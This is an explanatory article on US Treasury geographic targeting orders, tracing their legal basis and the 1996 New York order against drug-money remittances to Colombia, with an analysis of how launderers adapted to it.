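# Geographic targeting orders: temporary, local cuts in financial reporting thresholds and their use as a model for computing power

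## What a geographic targeting order is

A geographic targeting order is a temporary order from the US Treasury that requires specified kinds of business in a specified area to keep extra records and report transactions they would not normally have to. Usually it lowers a dollar threshold. For example, a money-transfer shop that usually reports only cash dealings above $10,000 might have to report everything from $1,000 up for six months because it is in one of a handful of counties. Congress created the power in 1988 to target drug money, and the Treasury has since used it on remittances, home purchases and suspected fraud. Some rules on artificial intelligence also set a fixed threshold, requiring companies to report when they exceed a certain amount of computing power. Geographic targeting orders show how a government can change such a threshold in one place for a few months without changing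 the general rule.

### The thresholds underneath

The orders are issued under the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law that requires American financial businesses to keep records and file reports for investigators. Its declared purpose, in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2011), is to obtain reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that now also issues the targeting orders. FinCEN stores and analyses the reports and passes the results to law enforcement agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*.

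The most relevant report here is the currency transaction report. *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a financial institution to file one for each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment in cash "of more than $10,000" (casinos have their own rule). The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution for this purpose. Ordinary shops and dealers must file a similar report when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. These reports are required even if nobody suspects anything. Suspicious activity reports start at lower amounts ($2,000 or $5,000 in the main cases) but depend on an employee noticing something that looks wrong.

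The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in a comment letter to bank regulators that $10,000 would buy two Corvettes when the threshold was new. Inflation has therefore lowered the national threshold in real terms over the past half century. GAO found that the number of reports had risen by about 62 percent since fiscal year 2002 and thought inflation may have contributed.

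The regulation still set the general threshold at $10,000 in June 2026, and the figure appears unchanged in December. A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and have the Treasury adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). In July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director for an increase (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By mid-September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still only considering one (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Geographic targeting orders therefore lower thresholds in chosen places while much of Washington wants to raise the general threshold.

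Money transfers have a lower threshold and lighter requirements. For transfers of $3,000 or more, a bank or money transmitter must record the details and, under a companion rule called the Travel Rule, pass some of them to the next institution. The government doesn't receive this information automatically under either rule; investigators must request it. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to cut the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, and FinCEN had a matching plan for the Travel Rule. They withdrew both plans on 9 November 2026, leaving both thresholds at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Inflation has reduced the real value of this threshold too, with $3,000 now buying what $1,359 bought in 1995, according to Gayed's *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (2026).

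The system's weakness is that these thresholds are public. A courier who deposits $45,000 in drug cash at once triggers a report with a name on it. If the courier instead deposits $9,000 on each of five days, the bank files no currency transaction report, because it adds up a customer's cash only within a single day. Splitting the money among five separately owned remittance shops in one afternoon would also avoid a report, since no shop sees the others' customers. This is called structuring, and it is itself an offence under section 5324 of the Act. But someone has to spot the pattern first, and structuring is meant to prevent the automatic report.

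In 1988, Congress let the Treasury lower the threshold for currency transaction reports temporarily, and only where it saw reason to. These limits keep down the number of extra reports. A permanent national cut would add many more about people cashing wages or sending money home. GAO already counts unused reports as a problem and suggests raising the threshold to reduce them.

### Section 5326, element by element

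The power to issue geographic targeting orders comes from section 5326 of title 31, which Congress added through the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988. The Treasury wrote a rule setting out procedures for the orders the next year. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Geographic Reporting Of Certain Domestic Currency Transactions* (1989), a bulletin from the then regulator of savings institutions, reprints that rule with the Treasury's replies to 33 public comments. The replies are the best record of how officials understood the new power. In them, the Treasury said Congress had acted because of structuring below $10,000 "in certain areas of the country".

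Before issuing an order, the Secretary of the Treasury must find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that extra recordkeeping and reporting are necessary to carry out the Act's purposes or to prevent evasion of it. The Secretary may act alone or at the request of a federal or state law enforcement official. The current statute, *Records of certain domestic transactions* in the U.S. Code, does not require the Treasury to name a suspect, obtain a warrant or invite public comment on a particular order. In 1989 the Treasury described a somewhat stricter practice: before choosing an area, it would determine that there might be a significant level of drug money laundering or other crime there, in amounts below $10,000. That commitment appeared only in the explanatory text, not in the 1989 regulation or the present one. In 2025 and 2026, federal judges had to consider how much evidence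 "reasonable grounds" requires.

The Secretary can direct an order at any domestic financial institution or "nonfinancial trade or business", or a group of them, in a geographic area. The current regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of certain domestic transactions*, defines a geographic area as any area in one or more states, the District of Columbia or the territories, or a political subdivision of them. It sets no maximum size. The regulation also covers "any other person participating in the type of transaction", whom the statute mentions only as someone the business must gather information about.

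The Secretary may apply an order to any payment, receipt or transfer of funds at or above an amount the Secretary chooses. In 1989 several commenters asked for a minimum below which the Treasury could not set that amount, but officials refused, saying that law enforcement needs change. The business must obtain the information, keep a record of it and file a report. Since 1992 the Treasury has also been able to require a bank to ask a business customer for copies of earlier reports on the same money, and to notify the Treasury if the customer provides none.

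An order can last at most 180 days "unless renewed". The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal has to meet the same test as a first order, including a new finding. In 1989 commenters asked for a cap on renewals. The Treasury declined, while acknowledging Congress's admonition that orders be of "limited duration". Orders are thus temporary in that they expire without renewal, but repeated renewals can keep them in force for years.

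The Treasury at first only asked institutions to keep an order confidential, because it worried that criminals who learned where the lower threshold applied would move to a branch outside that area. It suggested that clerks tell customers who asked only that a federal regulation required the form. In 1992, Congress prohibited businesses under an order, and their staff, from disclosing the order's existence or terms except as the Secretary of the Treasury prescribes. The Secretary can therefore also make an order public, and FinCEN has published recent ones.

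The Act's general provisions set the penalties. In 1989 the Treasury described them as a civil penalty of up to $25,000 or the amount of the transaction (capped at $100,000), whichever was greater. A wilful violator also risked a criminal fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both.

Congress has amended the section three times, each time widening it.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
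| 18 November 1988 | Original text: financial institutions only; coins, currency and other monetary instruments; 60 days |
| 28 October 1992 | Ban on disclosure; power to make banks collect copies of earlier reports |
| 26 October 2001 | Nonfinancial trades and businesses added; limit raised from 60 to 180 days |
| 2 August 2017 | "Funds" replaces coins, currency and monetary instruments; "and prevent evasions" becomes "or to prevent evasions" |

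The 2001 changes came in the USA PATRIOT Act, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Tripling the time limit cut the number of renewals a year-long order needs from about six to about two. The word "funds" covers wire transfers, which involve neither coins nor banknotes. On a plain reading, replacing "and" with "or" lets the Secretary issue an order that is necessary either to serve the Act's purposes or to stop evasion, whereas the 1988 text required both.

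### What an order can vary

The regulation has the Secretary fix, in each order, the dollar amount, the types of transaction in or out, the reporting form, the delivery address, the start and end dates, a Treasury contact and how long the business must keep the records. Read together with the statute, that leaves the Treasury about eight settings to choose:

- Place. In 1989 officials expected the first areas to range from "a few city blocks" to a major metropolitan area.
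- Type of business, which since 2001 need not be a financial one.
- Type of transaction: all cash dealings, say, or only purchases of money orders. The 1989 rule also allowed for targeting certain types of customer.
- Destination. Neither the statute nor the regulation lists it separately; it follows from the power to single out a class of transactions.
- Threshold, with no floor.
- Duration, up to 180 days at a time.
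- Filing speed. The Treasury expected in 1989 to want most reports soon after the transaction, and within the 15 days then allowed for ordinary cash reports.
- Secrecy, since the Secretary decides who may know.

An invented order, for a town and a country that do not exist, puts them together:

> From 1 March to 27 August, every money transmitter with an office in Port Clement must report each cash transfer of $1,500 or more to a recipient in Ruritania. It must record the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, file the report within five days and keep a copy for five years. It may not tell customers about this order.

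Under the ordinary rules, a customer who pays $2,000 in cash to send to Ruritania triggers no report to FinCEN, and the sum is also below the $3,000 threshold for recordkeeping. Under the order, FinCEN receives the customer's name within the week. The customer can still avoid the report by sending $1,400, going to the next town, or wiring the money to a cousin in a country bordering Ruritania. The Treasury can respond by lowering the threshold, widening the area, or adding countries. It can do this before the order expires, because a revision takes effect once the Secretary puts it in writing.

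Targeting small areas created practical problems for the businesses inside them. Most of the 1989 commenters could not set their computers to a lower threshold for a single branch, and warned that they would have to process the reports by hand, with more errors. The Treasury responded by requiring banks to add together only the transactions at the targeted branch, and did not require them to buy new hardware or software. Estimates of the notice needed before an order took effect ranged from 10 to 90 days, but the Treasury declined to promise a fixed period. While an order was in force, banks could keep existing exemptions for cash-heavy customers but could not grant new ones.

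### Lowering a threshold and creating a duty

Transmitters in Port Clement already had to report cash dealings above $10,000, and the order lowers that threshold for one kind of transfer. A real example is FinCEN's border order of March 2026. FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) required money services businesses (non-bank firms that send money, cash cheques or exchange currency) in certain counties and ZIP codes of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to file currency transaction reports for transactions of $1,000 or more. The order ran for 180 days, from 7 March to 2 September, and newly covered businesses had until 6 April to comply.

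Other orders create a new reporting duty. From 12 February to 10 August 2026 (also 180 days), banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties had to report certain payments of $3,000 or more on a special template, according to PolicyRisk's *Minnesota Banks Must Track and Report Large Cash Transactions Starting February*. They also had to state whether the money came from government contracts or benefit programmes, a detail chosen to fit the fraud that investigators suspected. The recordkeeping rule for transfers already started at $3,000, but the order required businesses to send information to FinCEN.

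A business under a lowered threshold fills in more copies of a form its staff already know, which is why the Treasury chose the ordinary cash report in 1989. An order that creates a new duty requires a new form and questions that clerks have never asked customers. Its results are also harder to judge, because FinCEN may have no earlier reports of the same kind. When FinCEN lowers a threshold, it can compare the new reports with years of reports above $10,000 from the same area, though it still knows little about the smaller transactions before the order began.

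## The first orders and the design of the New York order, 1988 to 1996

The Treasury used its new power only twice in the first seven years, in Phoenix in 1989 and in Houston in 1991. The third order, for New York in August 1996, established the tool's reputation. Ramasastry (1998) wrote in *The Geographic Targeting Order* that the orders had only recently proved effective against money laundering and cited New York as a major victory. There is also a much fuller record of how officials chose the businesses, the threshold and the staff for New York than for the earlier orders.

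### Phoenix and Houston

The federal government had first tried to lower the threshold nationwide. In August 1986 the House of Representatives considered a bill that would have let the Treasury demand reports on cash transactions above $3,000, but that version never became law. The Treasury proposed a narrower rule the same month. Anyone buying cashier's cheques, money orders or traveller's cheques with $3,000 or more in cash would have had to sign a statement saying whether they had bought over $10,000 worth that day. The seller would have reported anyone who said yes or refused to answer. Most of the roughly 300 comments opposed the lower figure, and the Treasury withdrew the plan in February 1988 as "not advisable at this time". FinCEN's *Proposed Amendments to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1997) recounts this history.

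Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. In November 1988, less than nine months after the Treasury dropped its plan for a national cut in reporting thresholds, Congress gave it the power to lower them locally. The sequence suggests that a local cut was easier to accept than a national one, though it doesn't prove that legislators saw the local cut as a substitute.

The exact terms of the Phoenix and Houston orders are hard to establish. FinCEN counted them as the only earlier requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act with a threshold as low as $750, but did not say which businesses or transactions they covered. Raymond Kelly, the Treasury's Under Secretary for Enforcement, testified in March 1997 that both were "attacked in court", but he did not name the cases or give their outcomes (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *Use by the Department of the Treasury of the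 Geographic Targeting Order*, 1997). Section 5326 survived, since the Treasury went on using it, but a judge could still have blocked or narrowed one of the orders.

Before 1991 Houston had as many as 100 "giro houses", independent shops that sent money abroad and often shipped cargo or sold long-distance calls as well. They moved over $450 million a year, mostly to Colombia. By 1997 only eight still sent money to Colombia, and the total passing through giro houses had fallen to about $10 million. FinCEN credited the decline to state investigators, who searched 11 of the shops in late 1994 and 1995, and did not mention any effect of the 1991 order. Texas also had a permanent rule requiring identification for wire transfers over $1,000, which gave the investigators false names and addresses to look for. Houston is therefore weak evidence that targeting orders work, though investigators did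 learn there how the laundering was done.

### False invoices in New York

The New York order grew out of the El Dorado Task Force, which Treasury agencies set up in 1992 to investigate drug money laundering in the New York area. According to FinCEN's *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997), the task force had about 140 agents, police officers and support staff from 13 agencies, including the Customs Service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the city police and the state banking department. One of its operations, Wire Drill, used undercover work and wiretaps to investigate money transmitters.

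Most licensed transmitters in New York dealt with the public through agents, typically small storefronts. A customer gave the agent cash, a name, an address and the recipient's details. The agent typed this information into a computer, which produced an invoice, and deposited the cash in a bank account that the transmitter controlled. Each day the transmitter pooled the money from its agents and wired it abroad, where a local partner told the recipients to collect it.

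Corrupt agents kept to this routine but made up the customers. Suppose a trafficker's courier brings $60,000 to a storefront in Queens. The law requires the agent to report it because it is over $10,000, but the agent instead writes 24 invoices for $2,500, each with a different sender and a different recipient in Colombia. Every invoice is below both the $3,000 threshold for keeping records and the $10,000 threshold for reports. The agent can also use the invoices to explain the deposit to the bank, as investigators in Houston had found giro houses doing with false invoices.

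This is structuring, but the business does the splitting, so the courier needs to make only one visit. Reports based on suspicion could not expose it, because the clerk who should have been suspicious was part of the scheme. Transmitters also did not yet have the banks' general duty to file suspicious activity reports, and FinCEN did not propose one for them until May 1997.

The licensed companies had little reason to stop their agents. Martin O'Boyle, who ran the city police's Organized Crime Control Bureau, told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that a company could appoint as many agents as it liked and that nobody else screened them. Some companies let agents open at a new address after a police raid. Investigators found thousands of invoices with missing or false details, which the companies rarely questioned. They also found that companies had told agents they were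 worried about the average size of the agents' transactions. O'Boyle saw no honest reason for this, but a company would want to keep the average down if it knew that agents were splitting large sums.

The trade was also growing, from 42 licensed transmitters with 12,500 agents in New York in 1994 to 52 with 15,000 agents a year later. O'Boyle knew of no rise in immigration or incomes that would explain the growth. Representative Nydia Velázquez counted over 300 remittance shops within five blocks in Jackson Heights, Queens. Kelly had heard that the state employed three inspectors for the whole industry.

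Arresting agents one at a time could not keep up with this. Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, traced the order to a plan that the task force and Bonnie Klapper, a federal prosecutor, had settled on more than three years earlier. They would pursue small storefronts, work upwards and, if the evidence justified it, target the whole sector. Investigators built a database on the industry and its customers, using searches, subpoenas, undercover work and the records of transmitters and their banks.

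### Dividing the money by the households

The best-known piece of evidence compared the money sent to Colombia with the incomes of Colombian households in New York City. State banking figures showed that 12 transmitters were sending about $1.2 billion a year to South America, of which about $800 million went to Colombia. The census counted 25,521 Colombian households in the city, with a median income of about $27,000. The money sent to Colombia therefore came to about $31,000 a year per household, more than the median income.

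| Annual amount | Per household |
| --- | --- |
| $800 million (the 12 firms, to Colombia) | about $31,300 |
| $1.2 billion (the 12 firms, to all of South America) | about $47,000 |
| $80 million (Kelly's generous estimate of family remittances to Colombia) | about $3,100 |

To account for the money, the average household would have had to send home more than the median household earned. FinCEN put the amount each household would have had to send at approximately $30,000. Kelly told Congress it was $50,000, which is close to the result for all of South America and appears to come from dividing the wrong total. The Treasury's totals varied too. FinCEN's *Treasury Acts Against Flow of Dirty Money to Colombia*, released while the order was in force, reported that New York remitters sent more than $1.5 billion a year to Colombia alone, though that figure may cover more firms.

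The calculation is rough in other ways. O'Boyle multiplied the number of households by the median income of $27,000 to get a total of $689 million, less than the sum sent to Colombia. Actual total income is usually higher than this method gives, because a few households earn far more than the rest. The census also misses people, especially recent immigrants. The household count covered only the city, but the transmitters served the wider metropolitan area.

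None of this comes close to explaining the difference. Kelly's $80 million is about ten transfers of $320 per household per year, which is plausible for families supporting relatives. At that rate, about 255,000 households would be needed to send $800 million, so the census would have had to miss nine in ten of them. The $800 million also excludes any money families sent through other companies.

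A calculation about incomes can't show whose money the rest was, so O'Boyle's claim that there was "no other possible explanation" than drug proceeds is too strong. The evidence of a link to drugs came from the investigations. By May 1997 the task force's work had led to 97 convictions and over $10 million in forfeitures connected with laundering through licensed transmitters. On 24 July 1996, two weeks before the order took effect, one of the larger companies, Vigo Remittance Corp., pleaded guilty to structuring.

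### Choosing twelve companies

Three US attorneys, two from New York and one from New Jersey, asked for the order together with senior Customs and IRS officials. FinCEN staff reviewed the evidence and drafted the order with the prosecutors. Kelly issued it, and it took effect on 7 August 1996.

The order covered 12 licensed transmitters and their 1,600 agents. According to Litt, each of the 12 did more than 10 percent of its business sending money to Colombia. A test like that covers specialists but excludes a national company with only a small share of Colombian customers. The order covered just under a quarter of the state's licensed companies and roughly a tenth of its agents, based on 1995 totals. Still, the $1.2 billion that the 12 sent to South America equalled about a ninth of FinCEN's estimate for money transmitters nationwide in 1996, which FinCEN thought was low.

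Nobody had challenged the New York order in court by March 1997. Kelly credited the factual basis the task force had built. That is probably part of the reason, but there may be others. Litt said the industry largely supported the order, and a company that sued would have given the government a chance to present its evidence in public.

The decision to name specific companies looks more important now than it did then. In the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a ruling on a later border order, the judge read section 5326 as a power to investigate an identifiable business or group of businesses "based on particularized facts". The border order covered every money services business in 30 ZIP codes. The New York order, with its 12 named companies, fits the court's reading much better, although most of the 1,600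 agents came under it because of the company they worked for, not because of evidence about them individually.

### Why $750

The order applied to transfers of $750 or more. Law enforcement officials said legitimate transfers to Colombia usually ranged from $200 to $500, and Litt said that they set the threshold at one and a half times the upper end. In its 1997 proposal, FinCEN also cited a finding by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand that the average transfer abroad was about $320, less than half the threshold. Because that average covers every foreign destination, it is more useful as a check on the threshold than as an explanation of how it was chosen. FinCEN also noted that the largest postal money order, which many of the same customers used to pay bills, was $700.

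Under the old $3,000 threshold, an agent could write an invoice for $2,500, about eight times the size of an ordinary transfer, without keeping any special record. At $750, the agent in Queens with $60,000 to send needs about 86 invoices of $700 instead of 24 invoices of $2,500, and each extra invoice needs another invented sender and recipient. The extra invoices also make the fraud easier to detect by watching the shop. In Texas, where the identification threshold was $1,000, investigators counted the people who entered suspect shops and compared the number with the customers in the books. A lower threshold increases the mismatch between the two even when an agent keeps every invoice below it.

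For honest customers, the main burden was showing photo identification, which they had not needed below $3,000. Kelly considered this minor, but it could be an obstacle for some. FinCEN itself said that many people used transmitters because they lacked the credit or the documents to use a bank. Someone without acceptable identification could no longer send $750 or more at once. Velázquez asked the officials how they would avoid unfairly targeting law-abiding immigrants, and Litt answered that they had picked the threshold with this in mind. The usual range supports Litt on routine remittances, but it can't be used to tell how many families occasionally send $1,000 for a funeral or school fees.

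### Daily forms and weekly files

The order covered transfers "directly or indirectly" to Colombia, including money routed through a neighbouring country, if they were paid for in cash or in instruments payable to whoever holds them. Agents had to check the sender's photo identification and report the sender and recipient on a special form every day. The special form made this part of the order closer to a new duty than to a simple cut in the threshold. Agents and companies also had to report transactions that looked suspicious.

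Once a week the licensed companies sent in the same information electronically, which let investigators compare two accounts of each transfer. If an agent took $5,000 for Colombia and sent the invoice to the company but never filed the daily form, the transfer would appear in the company's weekly file with no matching form, and investigators would know which storefront to visit. The comparison was much less useful against an agent who invented seven customers sending about $700 each. Neither the agent nor the company had to report those transfers, so the two sets of records still matched. Catching that agent took surveillance, an informant or a company willing to question its agents.

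The reports went to a federal drug-trafficking office in New York and into a FinCEN database. Kelly estimated that the work took the equivalent of 30 full-time staff, about a fifth of the task force. He had heard that the state employed three inspectors for the whole industry. When a subcommittee member asked what it would cost to issue more orders elsewhere, Kelly said that the Treasury first had to find out how large the problem was in other cities.

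Under the law at the time, an order lasted 60 days, so the Treasury had to renew this one in October, December, February and April. It also used the renewals to widen the order, raising the number of transmitters from 12 to 22 in October and adding one more in April 1997. Official counts of the agents after October range from about 3,200 to 3,500.

### Preparing for the money to move

The New York planners assumed that criminals would move out of an order's reach, as the Treasury had feared in 1989. Litt told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that launderers would quickly learn to avoid the targeted transmitters and would then have to move millions of dollars in cash out of New York by car, plane or boat. FinCEN even published the $750 threshold, the destination and the expiry date while the order was in force.

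Prosecutors therefore had a plan ready for the day the order began. Investigators watched known sites where launderers broke down and repacked large amounts of cash or used it to buy money orders. Officers stepped up searches and seizures at airports and the border, and watched the known routes for moving cash out of the area. Police elsewhere in the country watched for the money in places where it had gone before. Prosecutors coordinated the local undercover operations in which agents posed as launderers or handled their cash. The Justice Department wrote through the US embassy to ask Colombia's banking superintendent to act against the businesses that paid out the money there.

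The order could thus be useful even if launderers never filled in a form. A $700 transfer is hard to find among thousands of family remittances, but a customs officer can open a suitcase or shipping container and seize the cash inside. This depended on having officers along the other routes. The previous October, Customs had told Representative Spencer Bachus, who chaired the hearing, that it examined only about one in 100 shipments. Bachus worried that the New York effort would be futile if the cash could leave that way. Kelly's answer was to use intelligence about shippers to decide which ones to search, since trade was growing and the Customs Service's resources had stayed mostly flat.

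## What happened to the money after August 1996

The companies under the New York order almost stopped sending transfers of $750 or more to Colombia. In March 1997 O'Boyle gave the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services figures for three large licensed transmitters. Their transfers above $750 had fallen from $67,481,936 to $2,147,543, or by 96.8 percent. The number of such transfers had fallen by 95.4 percent, so the remaining transfers were about 30 percent smaller on average. O'Boyle didn't say how long a period each total covered.

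The companies' total business with Colombia fell much less. Kelly put the drop at about 30 percent across the targeted transmitters. Litt put it at 70 to 80 percent for those that had done most of their business with Colombia. The two estimates are consistent only if these specialists sent less than about 40 percent of the money before the order, or if other targeted companies picked up some of their customers. FinCEN counted three transmitters that left the Colombian trade, one of which surrendered its licence just before the order took effect.

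Some officials described a much bigger effect, including Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, who said in May 1997 that the flow of drug money through these businesses had "virtually dried up" (*Remarks of Secretary Rubin*). The household calculation that helped justify the order suggests that much of the money kept flowing. A 30 percent cut takes the original 12 companies from $800 million a year to $560 million, still about $22,000 for every Colombian household in the city. If Kelly was right that families sent no more than about $80 million, the order removed about a third of the suspicious money and left roughly $480 million a year. However, Kelly called the 30 percent figure conservative.

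The fee for sending money to Colombia fell from 7 percent to 5 percent, an unplanned benefit for honest customers that saved a family about $6.40 on a typical transfer of $320. Officials didn't explain the drop. Launderers may have been keeping fees high because they would pay more than a family would to send money without being questioned, or the companies may have cut prices to compete for the remaining customers.

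### Under the threshold

Smaller transfers explain most of the gap between the 97 percent fall and the 30 percent fall. FinCEN reported that the number of transfers below $750 had "risen sharply" and that their total value appeared to have almost doubled. It concluded that a significant number of agents were splitting drug money to stay under the new threshold, even though they knew investigators were watching.

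FinCEN didn't publish dollar totals for the small transfers, but the three percentages are enough for a rough reconstruction. Suppose that large transfers fell by 96.8 percent at all 12 original companies, that small ones doubled, and that the total fell from $800 million to $560 million a year. Only one split fits:

| Transfers to Colombia, per year | Before the order | Under the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
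| $750 and over | about $530 million | about $17 million |
| Below $750 | about $270 million | about $540 million |
| Total | $800 million | $560 million |

On these numbers, large transfers fell by about $510 million a year, and about $270 million of that, roughly half, came back through the same companies in smaller amounts. The weakest assumption is that the other companies behaved like O'Boyle's three. But even if large transfers fell by only 80 percent overall, the share that came back would still be about half.

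This would have been easy to hide. Moving an extra $270 million a year in $700 invoices takes about 390,000 invoices, or less than one a day for each of the original 1,600 agents. Honest agents would have written none of these, so the corrupt ones must have written far more than the average, but a busy storefront could have hidden a few dozen a day among its legitimate invoices.

The task force searched 22 agents suspected of splitting transfers, and by May 1997 all but five of those businesses had closed. Five people had been indicted, four had pleaded guilty and three more faced arrest warrants. Stella Lopez, who owned and managed two remittance agencies, became the first person convicted under any targeting order when she pleaded guilty on 22 January 1997 to failing to file the required reports. In July 1997 Kelly said that six remitters had pleaded guilty or been indicted for evading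 the order, according to *Taking the Profit Out of Drug Trafficking* (1999), the House Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing that month. Two days earlier, prosecutors had charged one of New York's largest remitters.

These cases mattered because nobody had been convicted of breaking a targeting order before. But the 22 agents were fewer than one in 100 of those under the order, and the searches turned up a little over $500,000 in drug proceeds. FinCEN said it would consider civil penalties for violators whom prosecutors left alone, but this was a weak threat. According to the House Banking Committee's *The Operation of the Department of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that FinCEN took about 50 months on average to process a civil penalty case in 1997, up from 21 months in 1992.

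The order also produced less information than its design suggests. Litt told Congress that agents had filed very few reports, and took this as a sign that the order wasn't bothering honest customers. The small number also meant that launderers were mostly avoiding the form, so investigators learned more from missing reports that the order required and from the companies' own records than from the names on the forms.

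### Other companies, cities and countries

Customers don't seem to have switched on a large scale to transmitters outside the order, even though this was the simplest way around it and 40 of the state's 52 licensed companies were not covered at first. FinCEN reported that business with Colombia also fell at these transmitters, and inferred that a few high-level brokers controlled much of the money and had told everyone to stop using New York storefronts. This is plausible and would explain why the large transfers vanished so quickly. Uncovered companies might also have turned away Colombian business because they expected to be covered next, and the Treasury did add ten of them in October.

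Transmitters in other cities were a better option for launderers because the order applied only in New York. Kelly thought most of the missing money had physically left the New York area, either to go through transmitters elsewhere on the East Coast or to be smuggled abroad as cash. A year later Representative Bachus said launderers driven out of New York were using remitters in small towns up and down the coast (House Banking Committee). He gave no amounts and didn't name his source.

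Launderers could also change the country on the invoice. The order covered money sent to Colombia "indirectly", but a clerk handling a transfer to Panama couldn't know that someone would forward it to Colombia. FinCEN said there was "some basis" for concluding that Colombian money was going through transmitters in other Latin American countries, weaker language than it used for the small transfers. But it also argued that any rule aimed at one country would just create a "switching station" in another.

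In September 1997 the Treasury issued similar orders for transfers to the Dominican Republic. They covered 15 companies in and around New York and five in Puerto Rico, according to *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes* (2025), an article in a trade publication on money laundering. These orders were not necessarily aimed at the Colombian money, since traffickers also had Dominican proceeds to move. In its announcement, the Treasury compared the Colombian and Dominican efforts but did not say that one had caused the other.

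### Money orders, small accounts and importers

O'Boyle said several other methods had also grown since August 1996, but gave no figures. Launderers were buying more money orders and traveller's cheques, which are much less bulky than banknotes. They were also using more "smurf" accounts, ordinary bank accounts that hired helpers open to deposit drug cash in small amounts.

At a later hearing, the House Banking Committee's *Law Enforcement Efforts to Combat International Money Laundering* (1997), a former launderer testified behind a screen as "Ms. Doe" and explained how the accounts worked. In one case her helper put $30,000 into a Miami account through six deposits on two consecutive days. Helpers also signed blank cheques and posted them to Colombia, where brokers sold them. Banks had started to notice deposits well below $10,000, so launderers broke the money into smaller amounts, as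 they had at the storefronts. By October 1997 many deposits were between $1,000 and $3,000, according to Alvin James, an IRS agent who testified after Ms. Doe.

Congress worried most about traffickers using brokers to sell their dollars to Colombian importers, who paid for American goods with them while the traffickers received pesos at home. O'Boyle reported that this method was steadily increasing. By October 1997 Bachus believed that pressure on cash smuggling and remittances was pushing traffickers towards the brokers, who were now "probably their safest method". Investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of American drug proceeds already went this way.

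It's hard to say how much the New York order contributed to that. James stressed that the peso market had existed long before the drug trade used it, and nobody published an estimate from before August 1996 to compare with the later one. Brokers had also used remittance shops, among other places, to put their cash into the banking system. Ms. Doe had run such a shop and laundered about $14 million in a year. After losing the shops, brokers like her may have only had to find another way to deposit the same cash, rather than change the whole scheme.

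### Cash at the ports

Bulk cash is the only one of these routes with detailed figures, because officers count what they seize. O'Boyle reported that currency seizures had risen 40 percent at JFK Airport, 240 percent at Newark and 606 percent at Miami's seaport and airport since the order began. The Miami total included $17,327,651 that investigators had traced to New York City. Kelly put all Customs seizures since August at over $50 million.

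The Miami figure probably depends heavily on one investigation. Kelly showed the committee news clips of two seizures within a week of each other, one of $6.2 million and one of more than $9 million, packed into gutted stereos and water heaters bound for Colombia. The clips linked both to the same alleged traffickers in New York. Their total of about $15 million matches a 1996 Miami seizure that Allan Doody of the Customs Service later described as the largest ever at the border. He told the House Banking Committee that the information behind it came from the Drug Enforcement Administration and from state and local police. If this is the same money, one tip led to nearly a third of the $50 million and most of the cash traced to New York. The order may still be the reason the cash was in Miami, but seizures that resulted from a single lucky tip are weak evidence of a trend.

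Officials also gave different figures for the increase in seizures. Kelly said in March that the total was "four times higher" than in earlier years, FinCEN's proposed rule in May put it at "over three times higher", and Kelly said in July that it was up 400 percent, which would strictly mean five times as high. The amount seized was always given as about $50 million, but the period was six months in some statements and seven in others. In *U.S. Opens New Assault on Drug Cartel Money-Laundering*, the reporter David Sanger (1997) attributed the whole $50 million to the Kennedy, Newark and Boston airports, which can't be right if $15 million of it came from Miami.

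The figures for JFK are further apart. FinCEN announced that seizures there in the first half of the order's term were nine times as high as in the same period of 1995, and had stayed well above normal since. O'Boyle put the increase at 40 percent. An early burst that faded can't explain the gap, because three months at nine times the normal rate followed by four months with no seizures would still average almost four times normal. Perhaps one official counted dollars and the other counted seizures, or 1995 was an unusually quiet year. I would put little weight on either number and more on the finding that seizures rose three to five times along the coast.

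### The missing $140 million

Thirty percent of $800 million a year is $240 million, so by a rough estimate the targeted companies handled $140 million less than normal in the order's first seven months. Officers seized about $50 million in that time. Even if all of it came from that $140 million, about $90 million left New York some other way or was still there.

Customs would have seized some of that $50 million without the order. Based on the multiples officials gave, normal seizures would have been $10 million to $17 million, so the extra seizures came to $33 million to $40 million, or 24 to 29 percent of the missing money. The $17.3 million traced to New York City is about 12 percent of the missing money.

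Several things could move the estimate:

- The $800 million covers the original 12 companies, but the order had reached 22 by October. If the 30 percent fall applies to the $1.5 billion a year that FinCEN attributed to New York remitters as a whole, the missing money comes to about $260 million.
- The remittance trade was growing quickly. Without the order the companies would probably have sent more than in the year before, so the true shortfall may be larger.
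- Some of the missing money was honest. A customer without photo identification might have sent less, or asked a friend to carry it.
- Kelly said that the cartel's cash "piled up" after August. Money in a stash house in Queens had left the transmitters without yet going anywhere else.

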